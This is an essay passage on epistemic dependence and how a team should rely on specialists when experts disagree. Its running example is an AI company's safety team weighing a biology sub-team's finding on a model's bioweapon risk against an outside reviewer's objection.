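# Relying on specialised colleagues when experts disagree

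## What it means to rely on a specialist when other experts disagree

People in technical organisations accept many conclusions they could not check themselves, because the organisation has split the work among specialists. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief based on reasons that someone else has and you do not. It causes little trouble until another competent person examines a specialist's conclusion and rejects it, and the people who rely on that conclusion cannot settle the disagreement themselves.

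Suppose a company has trained a new AI model, and its safety team must judge whether the model could give dangerous help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company set a risk threshold in advance, and a model above it needs stronger safeguards before release. Most of the safety team are generalists, so they hand the question to a sub-team of biologists and will use its finding as a premise. The sub-team designs and runs tests, then reports 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold. The safety team cannot redo this work. Then a biologist from outside the company reviews the results and objects that the tests leave out the steps at which a novice would most need help.

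The sub-team must now decide whether to revise its finding, and the company's leadership must decide whether to release the model. Between them, the safety team must decide whether it can still rely on the finding in its own conclusion. Other people will rely on that conclusion, which may go into a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use) or a risk report (a developer's account of the dangers it thinks its models pose and its grounds for thinking so). If the safety team stops acting on the finding because of the dissent, it overrides the sub-team, even if it doesn't adopt the opposite finding.

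### Hardwig on believing what you cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) described this kind of reliance as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a proposition. B may not have done the inquiry or be competent to do it, and may be unable to judge A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig held that B's belief can still be rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

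Hardwig's main example is a physics article with 99 authors, on how often a beam of high-energy photons produces charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team divided into five regional groups, looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that showed charm. Many of the 99 would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory as the result might require. Most theoreticians could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the apparatus. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence for it, or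 the knower is the whole group rather than any single member.

A safety team that declares a model safe is in much the same position. It combines a biological finding with findings from other specialists and draws an inference that no one there could defend in full. Hardwig mentions in a footnote that a few people drafted the physics article, but the team then met to argue over the methods of analysis. This matters for safety teams too, because it shows that the physicists questioned the colleagues they relied on.

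Hardwig's second paper on the subject, from 1991, says that scientists have "no alternative to trust", and that they have to trust one another's character as well as one another's skill (quoted in Kappel 2014, *Believing on Trust*). A researcher in one specialty can seldom establish at first hand that a colleague in another is truthful, competent and conscientious. Self-interest does not reliably keep colleagues honest either, since they may catch cheats too rarely and work together too few times for the threat of a bad reputation to deter anyone. Kappel points out a tension between this and the earlier formula. Trust matters when team members lack sufficient reasons to believe that the others have done their parts properly. If they all had such reasons, a chain of justified beliefs would hold the team together without it.

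Kappel proposes that trust of this sort is a disposition to believe a source without first inferring that the source is reliable, and that it can ground knowledge when it discriminates between sources and responds to defeaters. A defeater is a consideration that, if true, removes or weakens the support for a conclusion. The reviewer's objection may be a defeater, because if the missing steps matter, the sub-team's 95% loses much of its support, although nobody has shown that the model is above the threshold.

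Hardwig holds that a layman like B may put criticisms to the expert but must let the expert judge them, because only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. He allows exceptions where the layman has grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. This is sensible advice for an engineer on the safety team who has a hunch about virology, but it is no reason to dismiss an objection from the reviewer, who has the training. Hardwig's short and rather bleak advice for when experts disagree is that the layman should suspend belief or, where that is impossible or undesirable, settle on a belief by some admittedly nonrational route. In a footnote, he adds that a layman who can rank the experts may follow the best of them, though even the best will sometimes disagree.

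### Two views of disagreement between equals

A separate body of work covers how people should respond when they disagree. Its central term is "epistemic peer". Under the broad definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), your peer on a question is someone about as likely as you to answer it correctly, and your superior is someone more likely to. If you give a colleague a 90% chance of being right and yourself 80%, she is your superior. You have to make this comparison before you learn that you disagree, because otherwise you could rate anyone lower simply for disagreeing with you. The comparison depends on ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias, and an advantage in one can make up for a weakness in another.

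When a peer disagrees with you, you gain higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether you, or a source you rely on, assessed the original evidence well. Philosophers with conciliatory views think disagreement with a peer always calls for less confidence, while those with steadfast views think it sometimes does not.

Much of the argument for conciliation rests on David Christensen's restaurant case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces. Friends agree to split a bill evenly. One works out in his head that each owes $43, and another, whose record at such sums is just as good, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first should now regard the two answers as about equally likely. He could discount her answer if she had drunk too much or if he alone had checked his sum. He could not discount it by arguing that the right answer is $43, since that is what they disagree about. The best-known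 conciliatory view, the equal weight view, generalises from this. It holds that when two peers disagree and know no one else's opinion on the matter, they should meet in the middle. If one is 70% confident and the other 30%, both should move to 50%.

In 2005, Thomas Kelly argued for standing firm. Suppose you have assessed a body of evidence, and then learn that a peer has drawn a conclusion from the same evidence. Her belief is some indication of what that evidence supports. But Kelly argued that it is not further evidence about the disputed question itself, because it stands in for evidence you have already counted, and counting it too would count that evidence twice. He added that people giving reasons for a view do not normally cite the fact that someone holds it. Defenders of equal weight reply that citing your own belief as evidence sounds odd only because the listener already knows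 you hold it, and that the belief may still be evidence.

Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, a collection of essays from both camps, note that none of their contributors, including those who defend steadfastness, thinks one can always safely ignore a peer. They explain that peers, in the debate's technical sense, "literally share all evidence" and are equal in the abilities and dispositions they bring to interpreting it. Real people rarely if ever meet that standard, and Feldman and Warfield leave open how far conclusions about these idealised peers apply to them.

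These views about peers carry over badly to the safety team. The sub-team and the reviewer may be something like peers. If the reviewer puts the chance that the model is below the threshold at 35%, the equal weight view would have both of them move to 65%. But the safety team is not a peer of either. It is like a diner who cannot do sums, has heard $43 from the friend who always does them, and now hears $45 from someone at the next table. She has no calculation of her own to stand by. Kelly's worry about double counting does not apply to her either, because she never counted the evidence in the first place and has it only through her friend's answer. She needs to know how likely each of the other two is to be right, which the literature on peers mostly stipulates.

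When nobody has good reason to think either party is better placed to judge, the right response to disagreement is plausibly the same as for peers. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion compares the situation to judging two people's weights. They are unlikely to weigh exactly the same, but that makes no practical difference if nothing indicates which is heavier. A safety team that knows little about the reviewer's competence therefore cannot use its ignorance as a reason to set her objection aside.

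### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Deference here means adopting another person's judgement because it is theirs, without assessing the reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about what happens to your own reasons when you defer.

On Linda Zagzebski's model, an authority's judgement replaces a person's own reasons. Lackey, who rejects the model, explains it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* using Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. She still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she does not weigh these facts when deciding to stop. In the same way, someone who accepts an expert's authority keeps her own thoughts on the subject but gives them no weight.

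The main argument for replacement, from the philosopher of law Joseph Raz, concerns track records. Suppose an expert makes fewer mistakes than you on some range of questions. If you form your own view each time and only give extra weight to the expert's, you will have the expert's error rate when you side with the expert but your own higher rate when you don't. You reach the expert's level only by following the expert's judgement every time. Zagzebski adds experiments in which people and rats predict which of two lights will flash. If green comes up 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green about 75% of the time, and if their guesses are otherwise random, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 plus 0.25 × 0.25).

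Lackey has two good replies. First, the argument supports following the expert every time, but you could do that by treating her word as evidence that always outweighs your own, rather than as a replacement for it. Second, some policies would do better than constant obedience, such as following the expert except when you know she is wrong. That is true, but it helps only people who can recognise the exceptions, and a generalist who feels certain about a point of microbiology will often be mistaken. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, similarly argues that replacement looks best as a rule for people who know they tend to overrate their own judgement. He suggests that below some level of competence, weighing your own reading of technical evidence is likely to make things worse.

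Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisers. An expert's word is evidence, often very strong, which you weigh alongside your other evidence, as a jury weighs expert witnesses. Hardwig would have resisted this, since he thought B's reasons for trusting A were not evidence for the proposition. Worsnip reports that more recent work has moved away from that restriction and treats a reliable person's assertion as evidence, in the ordinary sense, for what they assert.

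As long as no one disputes the sub-team's finding, the safety team should work with a figure close to 95% under either model. The two models lead to different answers once the reviewer writes in to disagree.

On the replacement model, the team's response depends on whom it recognises as an authority. If only the sub-team has that standing, its verdict replaces all other reasons, including the reviewer's objection, and confidence stays at 95%. It is hard to accept that a qualified critic should make no difference. If the reviewer is an authority too, the team holds two replacing reasons that contradict each other. Lackey argues that the model cannot resolve this conflict, because picking the better supported of the two would be weighing. In Worsnip's account, Michael Huemer, who also defends wholesale deference, has a consistent answer, which is to suspend judgement, because if the experts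 have not settled the question, you are even less likely to. Zagzebski has another possible response, since she grants that an outrageous instruction, such as a doctor's order to take 4,000 pills an hour, can defeat your belief that the doctor is an authority. The safety team might likewise treat the objection as a reason to doubt the sub-team's standing. But it would then have to compare the sub-team's report with other information, and Lackey objects that this is still weighing.

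On the adviser model, the team now has two pieces of expert evidence instead of one, and its confidence should fall by an amount that depends on how good each is. Lackey also expects an adviser to offer more than a verdict. She describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague mentioned it in passing. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is true, but she cannot answer questions about the tests, so Lackey thinks it is improper for her, as the expert, to assert it flatly. A safety team that has put "95%" into a safety case with no explanation is in the same position when the reviewer asks why the tests skipped certain steps. The team can at least ask the sub-team for an answer and ask the reviewer what result would satisfy her.

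The adviser model has a weakness when experts disagree. Lackey says that even when you cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable, you can tell which explains things better, listens better or has the more open mind. These qualities are welcome in a colleague, but they are poor evidence that the colleague is right about whether a model is below a risk threshold. The team lacks the expertise to assess its biologists' work properly, so a fluent argument can mislead it. *Trust in Science* calls this kind of dependence opaque. Alvin Goldman's list of the evidence available to a novice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia gives in full, is more useful. It includes the experts' arguments, the agreement of further experts, appraisals of the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their past records. The team can look into all of these except the arguments without redoing any biology.

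Both models therefore partly apply to this team. It should give its own reading of the biological data little or no weight, much as Zagzebski recommends. But it still has to weigh the biologists against each other, and Lackey is right that no rule of replacement can do that.

### Belief, inquiry and action

Even if the safety team weighed the experts' views perfectly, the resulting number would not fully answer the question "Should we still rely on the sub-team?" That question combines what to believe, what to keep investigating and what to do, and the answers can differ.

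A person can hold a belief with any degree of confidence, or suspend judgement, but must still either act or not act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a doctor's colleagues are evenly split between surgery and medication. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but the patient goes without surgery in the meantime. Similarly, while the company puts off its decision about an unreleased model, the model stays unreleased. The choice also depends on more than the level of confidence, since 65% might be ample for a trial with a few vetted users and far too low for a public release.

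Catherine Elgin, in Feldman and Warfield's collection, argues that people can rationally go on accepting a claim despite disagreement, because doing so can be valuable enough to justify it. Bjørn Hallsson and Kappel have argued that a dispute can go better when each side looks for reasons in its own favour. The biology sub-team might therefore help the inquiry by continuing to defend its finding and building the best case for it, even after the safety team has lowered its confidence and the company has put the release on hold.

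## Whether dividing the work is a reason to stay confident

In 2020 Hallsson and Kappel argued that an inquiry can gain when each side defends its own view, and that this gain can give people an epistemic reason, meaning one that concerns getting at the truth, to stay confident in what they are defending. If they are right, the sub-team might be entitled to stay 95% confident in its finding even though an equally good judge rejects it, because the two sides are about to argue it out.

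An organisation that divides its work would be mistaken to take this as general permission to trust its specialists, mainly because Hallsson and Kappel have in mind people who take opposite sides of one question, whereas the safety team has split a large question into parts and given one part to biologists.

### How opponents share out the work

The argument starts from a human failing. Hallsson (2018), in *Disagreement and motivated reasoning*, describes motivated reasoning as a tendency to construe evidence so that it supports a conclusion one wants. Two people who disagree can look at the same body of evidence and come away further apart than before, which psychologists call belief polarisation. Hallsson and Kappel accept all this. They add that the same bias makes people work hard for their own side, and that a discussion can put the work to use. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

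1. People who disagree search harder for reasons on their own side, and for faults in the other side's reasons, than they would if they had no side.
2. When they discuss the question, each side hears what the other has found, so both end up with more of the relevant reasons than either would have gathered alone.
3. Beliefs that people form after such a discussion tend to fit the evidence better.
4. So when staying confident promotes a fruitful discussion of this kind, people have an epistemic reason to stay confident, even against a peer.

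Hallsson and Kappel call this the deliberative division of epistemic labour and regard it as a distinct kind of epistemic dependence. In Hardwig's cases, B relies on A for the reasons supporting something B believes. Here each side relies on an opponent for the reasons it would have missed. The sub-team might look for evidence that novices can already get help elsewhere with the steps missing from its tests, so that the model adds little. The reviewer might look for evidence that novices usually fail at those steps, and neither would have looked as hard for the other's evidence.

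Hallsson and Kappel's argument conflicts with conciliatory views, but it also differs from the usual case for the steadfast view. Kelly based the case for standing firm on evidence already available, while Hallsson and Kappel base theirs on evidence and arguments still to come.

Psychologists have good evidence that people judge their own reasons more leniently than other people's. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had participants solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, and later showed them one of their own justifications as if somebody else had written it. More than half of those who believed this rejected the argument. They rejected it more often when their original answer had been wrong, so the extra severity was somewhat useful.

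Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, built a general theory on findings of this sort. They hold that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments for other people and to assess theirs. If so, it is unsurprising that a lone reasoner is strongly biased towards her own view, since she has no one else to assess her arguments. On this theory, people should do better when they discuss a question with others who disagree, and a like-minded group should tend to become more fixed in the view it started with. The biology sub-team may have been such a group until the reviewer wrote in.

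### A card puzzle, alone and in company

The most striking evidence that discussion helps comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but nothing behind it could break the rule, which allows consonants to be paired with even numbers.

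In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to undergraduates, some working alone and others in groups of five or six. Only 9% of those working alone chose the right two cards, compared with 70% of the groups that discussed the puzzle from the start and 80% of the groups whose members had first tried it by themselves.

The groups did far better than they would have if one member had solved the puzzle and the rest had copied her. If each person has a 9% chance of solving it, a group of five has a 38% chance of including at least one solver (1 − 0.91⁵), and a group of six has a 43% chance. Moshman and Geil attribute the difference to members reasoning together, not to imitation or pressure.

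Later researchers found smaller but still large gains. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu reported 9% for individuals and 50% for groups in 2007, and Mercier and colleagues reported 20% and 63% in 2016. In experiments from 2014, Trouche and colleagues found that the exchange of arguments, rather than members' confidence, explained most of the groups' advantage. This supports Hallsson and Kappel's claim that pooling reasons improves beliefs, but it gives less support to the idea that confidence itself does good.

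The puzzle also differs from most disputes between experts in that, once someone explains why the 7 matters, almost anyone can see that she is right. People are therefore quick to accept a good argument and unlikely to accept a bad one. When a virologist explains why a gap in a test does not matter, the generalists on the safety team cannot check the explanation this way. Even the reviewer may find it plausible without being able to tell whether it is true.

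### A hiring decision with scattered information

A second experiment is closer to a team's situation, because its participants held different information. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each with ten attributes. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and the other three candidates each had four good and six bad.

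No student saw the full list. The researchers gave all three members of a group every good attribute of the weaker candidates, but split the bad ones among them. For C, they gave everyone all three bad attributes and the same good one, and split the other six good ones among them. Each student therefore saw four good points and two bad ones for every weak candidate, and three of each for C. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because people can identify the best choice only by combining what they know.

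The students studied their sheets, wrote down which candidate they preferred and handed everything in. The researchers then formed groups based on how members' preferences agreed or differed. They told every group that its members had some different information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and they required a unanimous choice. Comparison groups had received the full list from the start.

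| Situation before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had the full list | 19 | 19 (100%) |
| Everyone preferred the same weak candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Everyone preferred a weak candidate, but not all the same one | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed and one preferred C | 42 | 26 (62%) |

Nobody in the third row's groups began with the right answer, yet these groups found it more often than the groups that began in agreement. An earlier study by Brodbeck and colleagues could not isolate this effect because its three-person groups chose among only three candidates. If all three members preferred different candidates, one of them already preferred the best one.

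The recordings suggest how disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with about 15 for groups that agreed. They brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 54%, and came back to it more often. They also learned nearly twice as many new facts from one another. In one of the groups that agreed, the members found that they liked the same candidate, chose that candidate and stopped without mentioning any information. The groups that disagreed also spent more time on C, and this accounted statistically for their better results.

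The effect of disagreement alone is fairly fragile. It narrowly passed the conventional test of statistical significance (p = 0.044), and it rests on 14 successes in 74 groups. Garold Stasser and William Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and found none: 12% of their conflicting groups succeeded, compared with 24% of their agreeing ones. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that the earlier experimenters tried to create disagreement by handing out conflicting information, and that at most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended preferences. This explanation is reasonable, but they also acknowledge that two opposing pairs, as in 1985, may behave differently from a group of three. Even in the 2006 experiment, about three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without anyone preferring C chose the wrong pilot.

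The main difficulty for Hallsson and Kappel's conclusion is that the researchers varied whether people disagreed at the start of the discussion, but didn't require anyone to stay confident during it. Because the choice had to be unanimous, all three members of each of the 12 successful groups in the third row had given up their first preference. Disagreement led the members to share the information, but they then had to change their minds to make use of it.

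In the experiment, every group with the full list chose C. When the researchers divided the same list among the members, the success rate fell to 35% overall. Dividing information lets a team handle more of it than any one person could, but it also creates a risk that a decisive combination of facts never comes up in one discussion. The safety team faces this risk even if each of its specialists does good work.

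### Present beliefs and later benefits

Even if discussion improves beliefs and staying confident makes discussion better, this might seem the wrong kind of reason to believe something. A prediction that an argument will be productive is not evidence that the model is below the risk threshold. Philosophers who think that only evidence can justify a belief will therefore not accept the prediction as a reason to stay confident.

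Hallsson and Kappel can answer that the benefit is at least epistemic. This puts them close to epistemic teleology, the view that whether you should hold a belief depends on how well holding it serves epistemic goals, such as having true beliefs. Selim Berker published an influential objection in 2013, which he traces to Roderick Firth. In the example, an atheist scientist wants a grant from a religious organisation. She is a bad liar, so she will get the money only if she really comes to believe in God. The grant would let her do research and learn a great many truths, but that gives her no epistemic reason to believe in God.

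Berker thinks such cases involve a mistake that critics also find in utilitarianism. John Rawls complained that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they accept a loss to one person for the sake of larger gains to others. In Berker's view, epistemic teleologists ignore the separateness of propositions when they accept a badly supported belief about one thing in exchange for better beliefs about others. Some philosophers, including Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Jeffrey Dunn, reply that at least some of these exchanges are permissible.

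A better reply here is that the deliberative case need not involve two propositions. The sub-team would stay confident now that the model is below the threshold in order to have a better supported belief about that same proposition later. This resembles putting up with a dentist's visit now for the sake of your own teeth next year, and few people object that this sacrifices one person to another. A philosopher could still resist by treating a person at two times as two people. Theories of "time-slice rationality" come close to this, since they hold that your beliefs yesterday bear on what it is rational for you to believe today in much the same way as someone else's beliefs do. But that view is contested, and it would be odd if Berker's objection needed it.

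The reply works for one person thinking about one question, but an organisation is seldom in that position. If the sub-team keeps an inflated figure while it argues, and the safety team puts that figure into a risk report, the safety team is misinformed today so that the sub-team may have a better belief next month. The loss and the gain fall on different people, which is much closer to what Rawls complained about, and the safety team has not agreed to the exchange.

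Even for the sub-team, the reply shows only that Berker's objection fails, not that a future benefit is present evidence. Hallsson himself argues elsewhere in the dissertation that when a disagreement is out in the open, biased handling of the evidence is incompatible with rationality, and that the polarised beliefs it produces are neither reliably formed nor well supported. This is consistent with the argument about deliberation, because a belief might lack adequate support and still be useful to keep for a while. But if someone then bases her own conclusion on that belief, the conclusion inherits the lack of support.

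It is also hard to see how the biologists can stay 95% confident on these grounds if they admit to themselves that they would be 70% confident without the coming discussion. They can say "95%" and argue as if they believed it, but they might be able to behave that way without holding the belief.

### Pursuing an idea without believing it

Philosophers of science found the same possibility when they asked how a research community should divide its effort. Philip Kitcher pointed out in 1990 that a community can do worse if every member makes the choice that looks best individually. Suppose ten researchers can use either of two methods. If all ten use the more promising one, they have an 80% chance of success. If only seven use it, their chance is still 75%, and the other three have a 40% chance with the rival method. If the two efforts are independent, the chance that at least one works is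 85% (1 − 0.25 × 0.60). The community should therefore want three people on the method that everyone thinks is worse. Kitcher suggested that less noble motives, such as a wish for credit in a field with fewer competitors, could help persuade researchers to choose it.

Nothing in this example requires the three to believe that their method is better. They only have to use it.

In work published in 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman also considered how scientists' beliefs change over time. He used simulations called bandit models, which Justin, Šešelja and colleagues explain clearly in *The Mix Matters*. The models treat theories as slot machines with unknown success rates. In each round, every simulated scientist picks a machine, tries it, shares the result with colleagues in their network and updates their estimates. In the version with graded confidence, the estimate for a machine is the number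 of successes divided by the number of trials, and the more trials a scientist has on record, the more firmly they hold the estimate. A scientist who starts with 10 successes and 10 failures has an estimate of 50%, and ten more successes raise it to 67%. If the scientist starts with 10,000 of each, the same ten successes barely change it.

In these models, if early tests of the better theory happen to go badly and everyone hears about them, everyone may switch to the worse theory. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the error. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped it after a large study in the 1950s found no bacteria, but it turned out to be largely right. Zollman found that scientists can reduce this risk by hearing from fewer colleagues or by starting with strong opinions that a few bad results will not shift.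 Either keeps some of them working on the unpopular theory for longer. When he combined the two, the diversity lasted too long and the group often failed to settle on the better theory in reasonable time, which is why he wrote of the benefit of "transient" diversity.

Strong opinions can therefore help a community, at least in a simulation. But the result is not very robust. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that the benefit of hearing from fewer colleagues depends heavily on the model's settings and appears mainly when the problem is hard.

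Some philosophers think that stubborn scientists are useful because they keep neglected theories alive. In 2021, Carlos Santana asked whether science could get this diversity with fewer drawbacks. He built a simulation in which some agents, the "mules", disagree strategically. Like other agents, a mule has a degree of confidence in each theory. But before choosing one to endorse, it divides its confidence in each by the natural logarithm of the number of researchers already working on it. Suppose a mule gives 60% to a theory with 20 researchers and 30% to one with three. The scores are about 0.20 and 0.27, so the mule endorses the second theory, even though it thinks that theory is only half as likely as the first.

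Santana concludes that arrangements with fewer drawbacks can provide at least part of the benefit that people credit to stubbornness. Researchers already hear more from colleagues who share their approach than from those who do not, and this alone keeps researchers working on several theories. On easy problems, neither the mules nor the structure of communication made much difference. Santana also found that where stubbornness does help, it still involves a willingness to change one's mind, because the mules are designed to track which theory is most probable and to switch theories when the evidence or the number of researchers changes.

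One of Santana's worries is that a scientist who professes more confidence than she has, for the good of the field, misleads the people who listen to her. Santana treats this as a kind of noble lie and thinks science should get rid of it where it can. The harm may be small when the scientist's readers are rival researchers, because they will check her work. It may be greater for the safety team, which cannot check its biologists' work in the same way.

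The clearest test of whether belief or pursuit does the work comes from Justin and colleagues. They begin with a simulation by Igor Douven from 2010, which seemed to show that conciliating slows science down. Each of Douven's agents has an opinion between 0 and 1 about some true value. In every round it forms a new opinion from two ingredients: an average of the existing opinions close to its own, and a noisy reading of the truth. If α is the weight on existing opinions, then

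new opinion = α × (average of nearby opinions) + (1 − α) × (noisy reading of the truth).

Douven's steadfast agents listen only to themselves and have α = 0.5. His conciliatory agents listen to anyone within 0.1 of their own opinion and have α = 0.9. The steadfast ones get moderately close to the truth quickly and then improve little. The conciliatory ones take longer but end up closer on average. Douven inferred that the right response to disagreement depends on whether you care more about speed or accuracy.

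Yet the two kinds of agent also differ in how much weight they give to new evidence. An agent closes about half of its remaining distance to the truth in each round when α = 0.5, but only about a tenth when α = 0.9. Most of the difference in speed must therefore come from this weighting, and someone who listens to colleagues can still give new evidence plenty of weight. Justin and colleagues likewise object that the results depend largely on α and that nothing in the literature on disagreement justifies these values. They also object more generally to Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt's argument that steadfast scientists uncover new evidence and look more closely at old assumptions. These are activities of inquiry, they argue, and a scientist can suspend judgement on a hypothesis while she continues to work on it.

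Justin and colleagues' bandit model uses separate rules for how simulated scientists change their beliefs when they disagree and for which theory they test next. When scientists always tested the theory they thought most likely to succeed, groups of steadfast scientists did better. When scientists also explored other theories, conciliation did not harm the group.

This is a problem for the last step of Hallsson and Kappel's argument. If people can lower their confidence and keep exploring, the benefits of disagreement give them little reason to stay confident. The biologists could lower their confidence to 70% and still spend the next fortnight building the best case for their finding.

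Hallsson and Kappel can fairly answer that simulated scientists have no pride. Their argument rests on how people actually reason, and people may put less effort into a case once they half doubt it. Some of the benefit of disagreement is probably lost when people argue without conviction. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues mention reviews which found that devil's advocates, who need not believe the side they argue, also improve group decisions, so sincere belief is not essential. How much of the benefit remains without it is an empirical question. An organisation can reasonably let its biologists feel as sure as they like while they argue, as long as it does not treat their confidence as a measure of how likely they are to be right.

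### Opponents and specialists

The phrase "division of labour" covers two arrangements that give quite different grounds for confidence. Hallsson and Kappel describe people who argue opposite sides of the same question, where the benefit comes from the argument between them. Hardwig describes people who cover different parts of a larger question, each contributing skill and time that others on the team do not have. The biology sub-team and the reviewer are arguing opposite sides, while the sub-team and the rest of the safety team are covering different parts.

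Hallsson and Kappel's reason for staying confident, whatever it is worth, applies only to the people who are arguing. A safety team might still reason, "We divide the work. Philosophers have shown that people who divide the work may stay confident when others disagree. So we may stay at 95%." The conclusion does not follow, because the generalists on the team are not arguing a side. They have no reasons of their own to find and defend, and a discussion between biologists will go just as well whether or not an engineer on the team is privately convinced.

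The prospect of a good discussion doesn't help the safety team decide whether the sub-team or the reviewer is right. If it is a reason for the sub-team to stay at 95%, it is equally a reason for the reviewer to stay at 35%. To choose between them, the safety team needs facts that differ between the two sides, such as who has seen the raw results or whose past judgements have held up.

The psychology behind the argument makes the sub-team's persistence less informative. *A Bayesian Solution to Hallsson's Puzzle* argues that disagreement from someone in the grip of motivated reasoning should not change your mind, however able the person is, because you could have predicted it and so learn nothing from it. The same is true of agreement. If the safety team expects its biologists to defend their finding against almost any criticism, the fact that they still stand by it after reading the reviewer's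 letter is very weak evidence that the letter is wrong. A new result or a specific answer about the missing steps would be much stronger evidence. If the reviewer has made a career of opposing AI releases, the team should be just as cautious about the mere fact that she objects, and look at what she has found.

The benefits also require a discussion to take place. Crooked Timber's *Skepticism and human reason* (2023) argues that a person's refusal to concede may force others to improve their claims, but its optimism depends on institutions that oblige people to debate and make it harder for them to gather around a shared mistake. A company can easily lack such institutions. If it files the reviewer's letter and the sub-team never has to answer it, the biologists' refusal to change their minds won't produce these benefits.

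Hallsson and Kappel's argument may give both sides some reason to hold their ground, but only while the discussion continues. Suppose the company gives the sub-team and the reviewer three weeks before a meeting on whether to release the model. In the first week the sub-team argues that the missing steps are unimportant, and the reviewer gives two reasons to think otherwise. They agree on an extra test, and the sub-team runs it. Once the results are in and neither side has anything to add, their confidence can no longer improve the discussion. If the sub-team is still at 95%, that confidence now has to be based on what the tests and arguments showed.

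If the meeting comes before the extra test is finished, the prospect of better evidence next month is a good reason to postpone the release, if the company can, and to keep both sides working. But that prospect doesn't make the model any more likely to be below the threshold today. If the company has to decide anyway, the safety team should use the probability that the existing evidence supports, without giving any weight to the prospect of further debate.

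## How far to rely on a sub-team before anyone objects

Before the reviewer writes in, the safety team has only its biologists' figure of 95% and must decide how far to rely on it. This decision also matters later, because an objection can only lower confidence from where it started, and a team that never asked why it trusted its biologists will struggle to say which of its reasons the objection has weakened. The first step is to find out which parts of the biologists' work someone else on the team could check.

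### Work that colleagues could check and work they could not

Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, distinguishes two ways scientists depend on one another, drawing partly on her observation of research groups. A scientist depends opaquely on a colleague if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's share of the work and to assess it in depth. If she has that expertise, her dependence is translucent. Wagenknecht adds that many cases fall between the two, because people often know something about a neighbouring specialty without having mastered it.

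Jebeile's *Collaborative practice, epistemic dependence and opacity* reports on cases from a molecular biology laboratory and a planetary science group. In such groups, results usually reach colleagues as physical objects or files, such as photographs, notebook pages or frozen samples. A colleague with the right training can examine these and decide for herself what they show. She must still assume that the experiment was done properly, because a mislabelled sample would mislead her too. Jebeile therefore calls this dependence translucent rather than transparent.

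Translucent and opaque dependence allow different checks. Where dependence is translucent, colleagues can check some or all of the work. The safety team's engineers, for example, can read the logs of the biologists' tests and redo some of the scoring. If one score in ten is wrong, rechecking a random 20 gives them an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the engineers cannot tell whether the tests include the tasks that would stop a novice. On that point their dependence is opaque, and they can check only who did the work and how. Most findings involve both kinds of dependence, so the team should separate them before deciding how far to trust the whole finding.

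Even people who could check everything usually should not. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, describe a haematologist, Sarah, whose laboratory sends her only the result of a blood test unless the staff find the data hard to interpret, in which case they send the data too. Sarah could analyse every sample, but in the easy cases she would lose time and reach the same answer. Bird and Hills think she can properly tell a patient that he is anaemic on the laboratory's word alone. This seems right, although it depends on the staff recognising which cases are difficult, because a sub-team that has overlooked a problem with its tests will not think to send anyone the data.

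Even people with the right skills may be unable to check a colleague's work. Jebeile studied how scientists processed data from the Herschel space telescope. Groups in several countries worked in sequence, each using the previous group's output, so an early error could pass into the final images. She lists several things that can make such work opaque, including undisclosed data, industrial property, and computer calculations that are hard to follow. A safety team that cannot check something should therefore ask whether it lacks the expertise or only the files, because files are much easier to obtain.

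The team also needs someone who can connect the biology to the rest of its argument. Andersen (2016), in *Collaboration, Interdisciplinarity, and the Epistemology of Contemporary Science*, calls this ability interlocking expertise. Someone who has it understands the other field's basic concepts well enough to fit two contributions together, but not well enough to replace the specialist. An engineer with this much biology might notice that "the model failed our troubleshooting test" has become "the model cannot help with troubleshooting" in the safety case. Andersen warns that critical scrutiny takes competence, and that a group drawn from many disciplines has no community of equals who could all scrutinise each result. Some of the biologists' work will therefore go unchecked unless the team finds another biologist.

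### Judging the expert instead of the work

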